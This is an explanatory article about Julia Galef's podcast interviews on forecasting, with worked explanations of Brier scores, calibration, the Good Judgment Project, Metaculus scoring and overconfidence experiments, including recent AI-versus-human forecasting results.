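# Julia Galef's Rationally Speaking interviews on forecasting, calibration and superforecasting

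## Julia Galef, the podcast and the vocabulary of forecasting

Julia Galef (born 1983) is an American writer and podcaster who focuses on how people weigh evidence and how confident they should be in their conclusions. Between 2015 and 2021 she interviewed several people who study or practise forecasting on her podcast, *Rationally Speaking*. The best known of them is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring how well people predict political and economic events. Much of the discussion in these interviews is about the practical skill of putting a number on an uncertain claim and later checking how accurate it was. Some of it is about forecasts that cannot be checked for a century, if ever.

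Galef has a degree in statistics from Columbia University. She described how she came to the subject in *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) She started in political science, grew frustrated with its lack of rigour, and moved to statistics by way of economics. She didn't blame political scientists for the lack of rigour, because nobody can run a randomised trial on countries or replay history.

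She then began a doctorate in economics but left after a year, partly because she wanted to work on many subjects and partly because of what she had seen of research. One professor told her, without embarrassment, about running small surveys beforehand to find the wording most likely to produce the wanted result in the published study. She became a freelance journalist and wrote for a while about architecture and urban design, but designers were puzzled or put off when she asked how they knew that a design worked. Scientists loved the question, so she moved to science journalism.

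In 2012 Galef co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. She left in 2016 to focus on writing. Her book *The Scout Mindset*, published in April 2021, argues for wanting to see things as they are, even when the truth is unwelcome, and includes exercises in calibration. *Julia Galef*, the author biography from her publisher, Penguin Random House, also calls her an adviser to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and mentions her work with the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker for which she ran discussions among experts who disagreed. The biography is undated and does not describe what the advising involved, but the role is relevant when she asks guests about the dangers of AI.

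### What the podcast is for

Galef and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci started *Rationally Speaking* in 2010, with the New York City Skeptics as sponsor. Pigliucci left in 2015 to work on other things, and their last episode together came out that April. According to Rationally Speaking's *About the podcast*, Galef has hosted alone ever since, recording and producing the episodes herself. Tetlock was a guest in October 2015, so the forecasting interviews all date from the years when she alone chose the guests.

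She told Wiblin that she had no grand plan when the show started, but by 2017 she could name a purpose: to promote an approach to epistemology, the study of what people can know and how. She said she always tries to ask questions along the lines of "what counts as good evidence and how confidently can we know things?" She also asks about the standards of the guest's field, how good those standards could be, and how much anyone could ever know about the question under study. That last question is important for forecasting because a person may forecast poorly out of bad habits, which training might correct, or because the outcome is close to unpredictable, in which case training won't help.

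Galef also likes to get guests thinking on the spot about what their research implies, instead of repeating answers they have given many times. On the show's home page, she lists two questions that help with this: what the guest has changed their mind about, and what the strongest arguments against their view are. In 2017, a typical episode reached about 35,000 listeners, and an occasional one reached about 100,000.

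When asked how confident they are, most guests can only offer a judgement, but a forecasting researcher can point to a record. Tetlock (2015) explained in *Edge Master Class 2015* that forecasting tournaments make this possible by requiring people to attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes within well-defined periods, so that someone can score their forecasts. "Tensions will rise in the region" can't be scored because it has no probability, clear outcome or deadline. "There is a 30% chance that the two countries will exchange fire before 1 June" can be scored in June, provided the organisers have settled beforehand what counts as an exchange of fire.

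Galef was less hopeful that the people with most power would take any of this up. She told Wiblin it would be "amazing" if legislators trained their judgement and worked on their calibration, but she thought incentives were most of the obstacle. Members of Congress are not rewarded for accuracy. The effects of their decisions come late and are hard to trace, while approval or blame comes immediately. Wiblin objected that most of them win re-election anyway and so have room to be reasonable. She replied that even a well-meaning politician with a safe seat would get little feedback on whether a decision had been right, and would still have to put in effort or accept unpopularity up front for the sake of accuracy.

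### The episodes on forecasting and confidence

Nine episodes matter most here. Their dates and subjects come from the show's archive, including *Ask a Mathematician, Ask a Physicist* (2018) and *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), and from two podcast directories, Play Podcasts' *Rationally Speaking Podcast* and My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking Podcast*.

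| Date | No. | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2015 | 145 | Philip Tetlock, psychologist | What the best forecasters in US government tournaments did right, and whether their skill carries over to other fields |
| 18 September 2016 | 168 | Don Moore, professor of management | The forms of overconfidence, and whether its benefits outweigh its costs |
| 2 October 2016 | 169 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, mathematician | Whether speculating about the far future has any point, given how badly people forecast |
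| 27 November 2016 | 173 | Brendan Nyhan, political scientist | Whether polls and models failed in the 2016 US election, and how surprising Trump's win should have been |
| 13 November 2017 | 197 | Doug Hubbard, author of *How to Measure Anything* | Why people believe that some things are impossible to quantify |
| 13 May 2018 | 208 | Annie Duke, former professional poker player | The role of luck in decisions, and whether admitting uncertainty looks weak |
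| 5 August 2018 | 214 | Anthony Aguirre, physicist | Metaculus, his website for pooling predictions about science and technology |
| 19 August 2018 | 215 | Anders Sandberg, futures researcher at Oxford | Why the long-term future deserves thought, and the objection that nobody can predict or steer it |
| 10 December 2021 | 262 | Toby Ord, philosopher | Threats to humanity's survival, AI among them, and how to estimate their probability |

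A few other episodes touch on the same subjects. In August 2017 the philosopher Amanda Askell (#190) discussed whether to round very small risks down to zero when the stakes are very large. Two months later the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith (#195) talked about which emerging technologies are most likely to arrive and which would be most dangerous. In March 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discussed why prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, seemed to lean towards Donald Trump. Rationally Speaking's *Intellectual honesty, cryptocurrency, & more* lists this among its topics.

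Even so, forecasting was a small part of the show. Most of its 263 episodes are about other subjects, such as obesity, kidney donation or the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Galef also covered forecasting outside her own podcast, interviewing Tetlock a second time in December 2021 as guest host of *The Ezra Klein Show*. According to Global Player, that episode also covered how the best forecasters approach questions like whether robots will replace white-collar workers.

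The podcast stopped after November 2019 and resumed about a year later. It stopped again after 23 December 2021, when Galef talked to the economist Michael Faye about giving cash to the poor. No new episode had appeared by spring 2026, when the directory Play Podcasts described the show as on hiatus or wound down and Galef's home page still listed the Faye interview as the latest episode. All the interviews, including any discussion of AI in them, therefore predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

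### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. A person is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they give 80% confidence prove true, and something similar holds for their claims at 60% and at 95%. A single prediction therefore can't show whether someone is calibrated. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may have been a mistake, or this may be one of the two cases in ten that it allowed for.

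Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The stated probability is written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is the square of the difference between the two numbers, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect record to 1 for someone who is completely certain and wrong every time.

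Suppose a type of event happens 80% of the time, and three people forecast many such events, each using one fixed probability throughout.

| Stated probability | Score when the event happens | Score when it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The averages weight the two outcomes by how often they occur, so the person who says 80% averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The person who says 95% does better whenever the event happens, which is most of the time, but has a worse average because the penalty for each miss is so large. The person who says 50% never receives a large penalty but has the worst average of the three.

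A little algebra gives the general rule. If the event really happens with frequency *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong number, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. People who want a good score therefore have no reason to raise their estimates to sound decisive or lower them to sound modest. The penalty grows with the square of the error. If *q* is 80%, saying 95% is off by 15 points and adds 0.0225, while saying 50% is off by 30 points and adds 0.09, four times as much. Saying 65% would add the same 0.0225 as saying 95%, because the penalty depends on the size of the error and not its direction.

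These are long-run averages, and luck can easily hide them in the short run. The person who says 95% scores 0.0375 better than the person who says 80% on each event that happens, but loses 0.2625, seven times as much, on each event that doesn't. Over ten events, the overconfident forecaster comes out ahead if no more than one fails to happen, which has about a 38% chance. Over a hundred events, the chance of coming out ahead falls to roughly 2.5%. A reputation built on a few bold forecasts is therefore weak evidence of skill, and tournaments need many questions.

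Published Brier scores come in two versions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won a US intelligence forecasting tournament that began in 2011. It used the version that adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, the event happening and not happening. On a yes-or-no question the two gaps are equal, so every score doubles. The three averages above become 0.32, 0.365 and 0.50, and the worst possible score becomes 2. A score of 0.25 is fairly good on the doubled scale, but on the single-outcome scale it is no better than always forecasting 50%.

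### Why calibration is not enough

A person can be perfectly calibrated and still give almost no useful information. Suppose the 8:15 train arrives on time on 80 out of 100 mornings. Ana knows this base rate, meaning how often the train is on time overall, and every morning she says it has an 80% chance of being on time. The train is on time in 80% of the cases where she says 80%, so she is perfectly calibrated. But her forecast is the same in sunshine and in snow, so it can't help a passenger decide which mornings to take the bus.

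Ben looks out of the window first. On 80 clear mornings he says 95%, and the train is on time on 76 of them. On 20 snowy mornings he says 20%, and it is on time on 4. He is as well calibrated as Ana, since 76 out of 80 is 95% and 4 out of 20 is 20%. Unlike Ana, he also shows discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what does not. Ana's Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.07.

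Carla also looks out of the window, but she says 100% on clear mornings and 0% on snowy ones. Her calibration is worse than Ana's, because 4 of the trains she gave 100% come late and 4 of those she gave 0% arrive on time. She still scores 0.08, half of Ana's 0.16 and only just behind Ben.

The score has three parts. The first is 0.16, the score for knowing only the base rate. The second is a credit, subtracted from the first, for sorting the mornings into groups with different rates of punctuality. It is the average squared distance between each group's rate and the overall 80%, weighted by the number of mornings. The clear mornings are 15 points away and the snowy ones 60, which gives a credit of 0.09. Ana doesn't sort the mornings, so she gets no credit. The third part is a penalty for poor calibration, which is added to the score. It is zero for Ana and Ben and 0.01 for Carla.

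Ana's forecast has some value, but it is only a first step. She does better than someone who says 50% every morning, and beginners often improve just by finding out how often something usually happens before they consider the particular case. The example also shows why calibration is easier to acquire than discrimination, since a person can be calibrated by always forecasting the base rate, while discrimination requires knowing what distinguishes one case from another.

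The starting figure of 0.16 is specific to this train and differs for other questions. If 1% of a large batch of events happen, someone who gives each event a 1% chance scores 0.0099 while knowing nothing about any one of them. Getting below 0.25 takes real insight when the events happen half the time. A Brier score alone is therefore weak evidence of skill, and people can be compared fairly only if they have answered the same questions.

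## Evidence from scored forecasts in the Tetlock and Metaculus interviews

Galef interviewed Tetlock in October 2015, just after the release of *Superforecasting*, the book he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner. According to Rationally Speaking's *Phil Tetlock on "Superforecasting"* (2015), they discussed what his teams of volunteers were doing right, the problem of meta-uncertainty, and how far skill at predicting politics or economics should carry over to other fields. Most of the research on these questions comes from a long study in which experts did badly and a government tournament in which volunteers did well.

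### Experts and the dart-throwing chimpanzee

According to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock began studying experts after noticing in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. The collapse of the Soviet Union didn't settle the disagreement. Conservatives credited Ronald Reagan's military spending, while liberals thought that the Soviet economy had been failing anyway and that Reagan had wasted the money. Neither camp had put probabilities on record, so neither could be proved wrong.

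Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and promised them anonymity. By 2003 they had given him more than 82,000 probability estimates, and in 2005 he published the results as *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question had three possible answers: something, such as economic growth or political freedom, would increase, decrease or stay the same.

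The chimpanzee in the book's best-known line represents a forecaster who gives each of the three answers a one-third chance. The average expert was roughly as accurate as that, but could still have known something about the questions. If the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all three answers, the chimpanzee scores 0.67 on every question. An expert who puts 80% on one answer and 10% on each of the others scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong, and so must be right about 57% of the time to match the chimpanzee. Such an expert who is right 55% of the time gets a worse score than the chimpanzee, despite picking the right answer more often than the 33% expected from blind guessing.

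Tetlock's experts were overconfident. Outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and outcomes they called certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. Specialists did hardly better than experts from other fields, and simple statistical rules, such as expecting the present trend to continue, beat most of the experts. But the experts clearly outperformed undergraduates who worked from short briefings, and they beat chance on questions about the coming year. Their accuracy fell towards chance only on questions looking three to five years ahead.

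*Calibration Training App*, a set of notes on Tetlock's interviews, describes the chimpanzee line as a "sound-bite" for more nuanced findings. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock warned that the results do not justify ignoring specialists.

### What the Good Judgment Project did right

After years of criticising forecasters, Tetlock turned to people who were good at forecasting, as Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games* recounts. He got his chance in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set five university-led teams the same questions. Examples in Econlib (2015) include whether the president of Tunisia would flee into exile within a month, whether an outbreak of bird flu in China would kill more than ten people, and whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year.

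IARPA asked nearly 500 such questions over four years, and thousands of volunteers gave the Good Judgment Project more than a million forecasts. Tetlock led the project with his wife, Mellers, and joked in his 2015 class that she "does the deep scientific work and I do the public relations."

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner report that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat the other university teams by 30% to 70%, and IARPA dropped those teams after two years. In a 2014 paper, *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and two colleagues estimated where the project's advantage came from.

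| Ingredient | What the project did | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Recruited better forecasters and kept them | About 10% of the advantage over rival programmes |
| Training | Taught base rates, averaging and common biases in under an hour | About 10% better than no training |
| Teaming | Had people share information in teams or trade in prediction markets | About 10% better than working alone |
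| Aggregation | Gave better forecasters more weight and adjusted the combined forecast | About 35% better than a plain average |

These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The figures for training and teaming are the most reliable because the project randomly assigned volunteers to those conditions.

Aggregation had the largest effect, and part of that effect came from extremising, which means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. Tetlock's example, which *Calibration Training App* also records, is President Obama asking his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound in Pakistan. If every adviser answered 70% after reading the same file, the president should conclude 70%. But if each knew something the others didn't, their agreement would be stronger evidence than any one opinion. With five advisers who started from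 50% and had entirely separate evidence, the odds would multiply to (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is nearly 99%. Real advisers share much of their information, so the right answer is between these two figures, and the project used past questions to work out how far to push the combined forecast.

Tetlock found the combined forecast hard to beat when he competed in the tournament's second year. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in *My Conversation with Philip Tetlock* (2020) that the algorithm was then beating more than 99% of the people whose forecasts it combined. He could have copied it, but he second-guessed it on questions where he thought its forecasts were too extreme, and he finished in the middle of the superforecasters.

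The superforecasters were roughly the top 2% of the project's volunteers. After the first year there were 58 of them out of 2,800, with a combined Brier score of 0.25 on the doubled scale, against 0.37 for everyone else. Some of that lead must have been luck, but if it had all been luck, the group would have fallen back to average the next year, and instead its lead grew. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and over the whole tournament they were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were 100 days ahead. The project put them into elite teams as soon as it had picked them, so the growing lead reflects the benefit of those teams as well as talent.

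### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Some popular accounts make a bigger claim for the project. According to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, the project's methods beat thousands of people in the intelligence services who had access to classified information. The figure usually cited is that superforecasters were 30% better than the analysts.

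Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin challenged this in 2022, in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They traced the figure to a comparison between the project's best aggregation method and a prediction market in which analysts traded. The comparison therefore involved different methods of combining forecasts as well as different forecasters. When the project's volunteers also traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts.

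The project had better methods for combining forecasts, but the comparison doesn't support the popular claim that its amateurs had better judgement than the analysts. This criticism doesn't affect the project's experiments on training and teaming, which never involved analysts. It is also impressive that volunteers who relied on public information could match professionals with secret files.

The benefit of teams is also in dispute. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says in *Not So Fast* that its randomised trials showed teams consistently beat individuals. The notes to The Studies Show's *Superforecasting* link to researchers' argument that teaming up doesn't make superforecasters better. Both could be right if ordinary forecasters learn from their teammates but superforecasters already look for opposing arguments on their own.

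### Meta-uncertainty

Meta-uncertainty is uncertainty about how far to trust one's own probability estimate. Suppose one coin has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses. Another coin is bent and has never been tossed, and nobody knows which side the bend favours. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, and both forecasts get the same Brier score.

If each coin comes up heads eight times in the next ten tosses, the estimate for the ordinary coin should barely move. For the bent coin, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should raise the estimate to 75%. (Laplace's rule is to add one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses, giving 9/12.) The difference between the coins matters even before the first toss to anyone betting on two heads in a row. The chance is 25% for the ordinary coin and 33% for the bent one, because a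 first head suggests that the bend favours heads.

A political forecast of 50% can rest on a lot of evidence or almost none. If a hundred polls show a tied race, one more poll shouldn't change the forecast much, but if the forecaster knows nothing about the country, the first piece of news should change it a lot. Tournaments measure some of this difference indirectly, because they also score revised forecasts. Anyone who misjudges how solid an estimate is will revise it too much or too little and lose accuracy. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015, from two years of data on 743 participants and 199 events, that frequent updating was one of the main predictors of accuracy. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues later found that the best forecasters tended to update in small steps.

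Meta-uncertainty is also one reason extremising works. A forecaster who suspects that other people know more will sensibly stay close to 50%. The average of many such forecasts also stays close to 50%, even though the group as a whole has the information that individual forecasters lack.

### Whether the skill carries over

In *Expert Political Judgment*, experts did about as well outside their speciality as inside it, which suggests that further knowledge of a subject soon stops improving forecasts. In the IARPA tournament, the same people predicted exiles, epidemics and exchange rates, and those who did well one year usually did well the next. So the skill transfers between topics, at least when the questions have the same form, with a deadline some months away, public evidence and someone to judge the outcome.

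Comparing superforecasters with specialists is a more demanding test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament on long-term risks. According to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. This is a good result for the superforecasters, who were working outside their own fields, but it is not a reason to prefer them to the experts.

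There is much less evidence about skill in "real life", a topic raised in the episode description. Few people record a probability before they change jobs or choose a business partner, and no one finds out how the alternative would have gone. A superforecaster's habits might well help with such decisions, but tournament scores can't show whether they do.

### Habits, fame and bureaucracy in the 2021 interview

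Galef's second interview with Tetlock, in December 2021, gave more attention to what ordinary people could copy from good forecasters and why institutions don't copy it. According to the show notes for *Predicting the Future Is Possible. 'Superforecasters' Know How* (2021), it covered good forecasters' habits of mind, the tendency of more famous experts to be less accurate, and resistance from government bureaucracies.

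In a paper recommended in the notes, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyse the explanations that forecasters wrote alongside their probabilities. The best forecasters referred more often to comparison classes (groups of similar past cases), wrote more about the past, and did more to weigh and reconcile conflicting arguments. One of the tournament's questions was whether Greece would leave the eurozone within six months. A forecaster with these habits might ask how often countries leave currency unions, start from that low rate, and then adjust for the state of Greek finances. The researchers also found that training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, made people's explanations look more like those of superforecasters. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn the habits, although it doesn't prove that the habits cause the accuracy.

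*Expert Political Judgment* found that experts whom the media consulted more often tended to be less accurate. Tetlock explains this using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs fit events into a single theory and speak with confidence, which makes for good television. Foxes combine several views and often qualify their claims with "however". They forecast better but get fewer media invitations. The correlation is a tendency across a group, so it doesn't show whether a particular famous expert is wrong.

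Tetlock told Cowen in 2020 that senior analysts see a forecasting tournament as a risk to their standing, which rests on experience and access. A good score would add little to it, while a bad one might show that a junior colleague forecasts better. On Tetlock's account, proof that the method works may even increase resistance, because a more credible score is a greater threat to those who could lose by it. Galef and Wiblin had also discussed in 2017 whether incentives in the intelligence community support sound thinking, and whether large institutions would adopt better tools if someone developed them.

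### Metaculus

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. On the podcast *AXRP*, Filan (2025) introduces him as the man behind Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In the Rationally Speaking episode *Anthony Aguirre on "Predicting the future of science and tech, with Metaculus"* (2018), he and Galef discussed why predictions about science and technology are useful, how to measure Metaculus's accuracy, why he chose not to run it as a traditional prediction market, and how to reward good forecasters.

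The description's example is whether SpaceX will land on Mars by 2030. Such forecasts help people who have to commit early, such as a funding agency planning instruments for a mission or a regulator drafting rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. They are also hard to make. On a Future of Life Institute podcast (2017), a year before he spoke to Galef, Aguirre discussed the difference between predicting an eclipse and predicting the weather. Technology has no equations of motion like those that give the date of an eclipse, so a forecaster has to work with probabilities, as with the weather.

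The Mars question also shows why the site's accuracy is hard to measure. It was open when Galef asked about it and still has years to run, so it has not counted towards the site's record. Questions with near deadlines resolve first, so any score for the site reflects its accuracy on those questions more than on the distant ones, where people might most want help.

Distant deadlines are a problem for prediction markets too. Suppose that in 2018 a contract promised $1 in 2030 if SpaceX had landed by then. A trader who thought the chance was 50%, and who could earn 3% a year elsewhere, would have paid only about 35 cents, because the money would be tied up for 12 years. Anyone who read that price as a probability would have been misled. A speaker in Asterisk's *Behind the scenes* points out that prediction markets become interesting only once they have a lot of trading volume, and by then the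 subject is already public knowledge.

Metaculus asks people directly for probabilities and awards them points. It can also ask for a whole distribution, such as the chance of a landing in each future year. In an interview with Labenz in *Scaling Superforecasting*, its chief executive, Deger Turan, contrasted such distributions with market prices.

The points come from a logarithmic rule. On a yes-or-no question, the site's baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Saying 50% earns nothing either way. Saying 80% earns 68 points if right and loses 132 if wrong, while saying 99% earns 99 and loses 564. As with the Brier score, people get the best average by stating what they really believe, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and someone who gives 0% to an event that happens loses infinitely many points.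 (The site avoids this by not accepting 0% or 100%.)

A second measure, the peer score, compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. A forecaster who copies the crowd scores about zero, while one who knows something the crowd has missed tends to score higher. People complained that under Metaculus's older points system, someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour on a single question. Averaging peer scores reduces that advantage, but it can also tempt people to answer only the questions they find easy.

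### The record in 2026 and the AI forecasters

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten Pros still outscored every individual bot.

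In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and did little updating, which is not how superforecasters normally work. The objection is reasonable, and the institute acknowledged that the data was old and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. But Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's reports of Pros leading the bots "by a large margin", and that lead has since almost disappeared.

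Other contests have had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's summer cup in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions used in tournaments.

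### Questions that scores don't reach

Scored forecasts show that, on questions with near deadlines and clear answers, some people are reliably better forecasters than others, an hour of training helps, and combining a crowd's forecasts well produces a more accurate forecast than almost all of its members make. Forecasters are much harder to test on other kinds of questions.

Conditional questions, for example, can't be fully scored. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A voter or investor wants to know the difference between two probabilities, the chance of a crash if the Democrats win and the chance if they lose. Only one of those election results will happen, so nobody can score the other forecast or the difference between the two.

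Forecasts of very unlikely events are hard to test for a different reason. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. If none happens, the result therefore favours the lower figure by only about five to two, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten, and both forecasters would have a Brier score of almost zero.

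## Experiments on overconfidence and the practice of calibration

Tournament scores provide little information about overconfidence in forecasts of very unlikely events, but psychologists can study overconfidence more easily by asking questions whose answers are already known. Don Moore, who does this at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley, was Galef's guest in September 2016 and told her that the word "overconfidence" covers three different things.

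Overestimation means thinking one has done better than one has, such as expecting eight right answers on a quiz and getting five. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high compared with other people. Overprecision means being more certain of one's beliefs than the evidence warrants. Researchers measure overprecision by asking people for ranges, such as a range they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. About nine in ten such ranges should contain the true figure, but in many experiments fewer than half do.

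Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores yet rank themselves below others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Justin Kruger found something similar in 1999, when students rated themselves above average at driving and below average at juggling.

Moore and the economist Paul Healy offered an explanation in 2008 that doesn't depend on vanity. Suppose a student expects to get about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and she gets 2. She can tell it was hard but doesn't know exactly how badly she did, so she guesses 3. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, at 4. If they also averaged 2, she has overestimated her own score and wrongly placed herself below average. On an easy quiz where everyone gets 9, the same reasoning might lead her to guess 8 for herself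 and 7 for the others, so she would underestimate her own score and wrongly place herself above average.

### Whether overconfidence is useful

Galef suggested to Moore that overconfidence might offset another bias, people's reluctance to take good long shots. Her example was a choice between $500 for sure and a one-in-ten chance of $10,000, which is worth $1,000 on average. Suppose a cautious person gambles only when the average payoff looks at least three times the sure sum. They would turn this gamble down at the true odds, but if they overestimated their chance at 15%, it would look worth $1,500 and they would take it.

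Moore replied that one should correct the first error, not add a second. The arithmetic supports him, because the two errors cancel only if they are the same size. If the cautious man overrates his chances fourfold, he will also give up $500 for a 4% chance of $10,000, which is worth $400. He will be overconfident, too, in decisions where caution was never the problem, such as how much to save in case a business fails.

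Taking the $500 can make sense for someone who needs it for this month's rent. The argument for long shots is stronger when there are many of them. Someone who takes ten such gambles has a 35% chance of winning nothing, but otherwise wins at least $10,000. Taking the sure sum every time would bring in $5,000.

Galef's position in *The Scout Mindset* is close to Moore's. She cites Elon Musk, who gave SpaceX roughly a one-in-ten chance of success when he founded it and went ahead because he thought the goal was worth it. The example shows that someone can know the odds are bad and still try. It is weaker evidence that this approach works in general, because founders who knew the odds and failed are less likely to appear in books. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Galef argues that self-serving reasoning has its uses, and had more when people lived in small bands and faced simple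 problems, but that people now rely on it too much.

### Calibration among tournament forecasters

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues studied 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 ordinary volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, excluding the superforecasters. The forecasts covered 344 questions over three years. The researchers measured confidence in each forecast as the probability the person gave to the outcome they thought most likely, then checked how often those outcomes happened.

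On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. An earlier review of laboratory studies had found an average gap of 9 points, and the experts in Tetlock's long study had averaged 12. The small gap is more impressive because the questions were hard. The sponsor had tried to exclude events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

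The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive either an hour of training in probability or no training.

| Condition | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

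Training mainly reduced people's confidence, and teamwork mainly improved their accuracy. Among people working alone, training cut overconfidence by more than half, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Trained teams were also less overconfident than untrained teams, at 0.7 points compared with 2.8, but the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's comparison of the four groups.

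Some errors were much larger than these averages suggest. Forecasters said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true. Of the forecasts made with 95% confidence, 90% came true. On a yes-or-no question, saying 100% when the true rate is 84% adds 0.0256 to the average Brier score, about 14 times the penalty for being 4.3 points too confident. The worst of these forecasts were made early in the time a question was open, when events could still easily change. A beginner could therefore improve a good deal just by not saying 100% about something months away.

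The forecasters also thought they knew less than their rivals while being slightly too sure of their own forecasts, the pattern Moore had described to Galef for hard tasks. In the second year, they rated their expertise on each question by placing themselves in one of five equal groups. The average rating should have been 3, but it was 2.44. Self-rated expertise was a poor guide to accuracy and calibration.

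The reason the group did so well is less clear. Even the untrained people working alone were better calibrated than the laboratory studies would suggest. Moore and colleagues suspected that regular feedback was important, but people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. The volunteers were also unusually well educated and motivated, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

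### Objections to stating probabilities

In 2017, Galef and Doug Hubbard, a consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, discussed why some people think "innovation" or "quality of life" can't be quantified. According to Play Podcasts, the reasons they covered include misunderstanding what a probability is, feeling that a number reduces something important, and refusing to break a taboo, such as the one against putting a price on human life.

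In his book, Hubbard answers partly by redefining measurement. He counts any observation that reduces uncertainty and can be expressed as a quantity, though many people think a measurement has to be exact. His "rule of five" shows how little data this can take. If a manager asks five randomly chosen employees how long they commute, there is a 93.75% chance that the median for the whole workforce lies between the shortest and longest answers. The median falls outside only if all five answers are above it or all five are below it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%.

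The taboo on pricing lives is harder to answer with a definition, but people who refuse to state a price still set one through their decisions. A council that turns down a $2 million crash barrier expected to save one life, and spends the money on resurfacing, has made a choice about what that life is worth. Writing the figure down doesn't establish what the right figure is, but it lets people argue about it and notice if the council spends ten times as much per life elsewhere.

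Another objection is that a forecaster who gives a probability can never be wrong. Many people raised it after Donald Trump won the US presidency in November 2016, and later that month Galef asked the political scientist Brendan Nyhan how surprising the result should have been. The best-known statistical models had put Trump's chance of winning at about 29% (FiveThirtyEight), 15% (*New York Times*) and 2% (*Huffington Post*).

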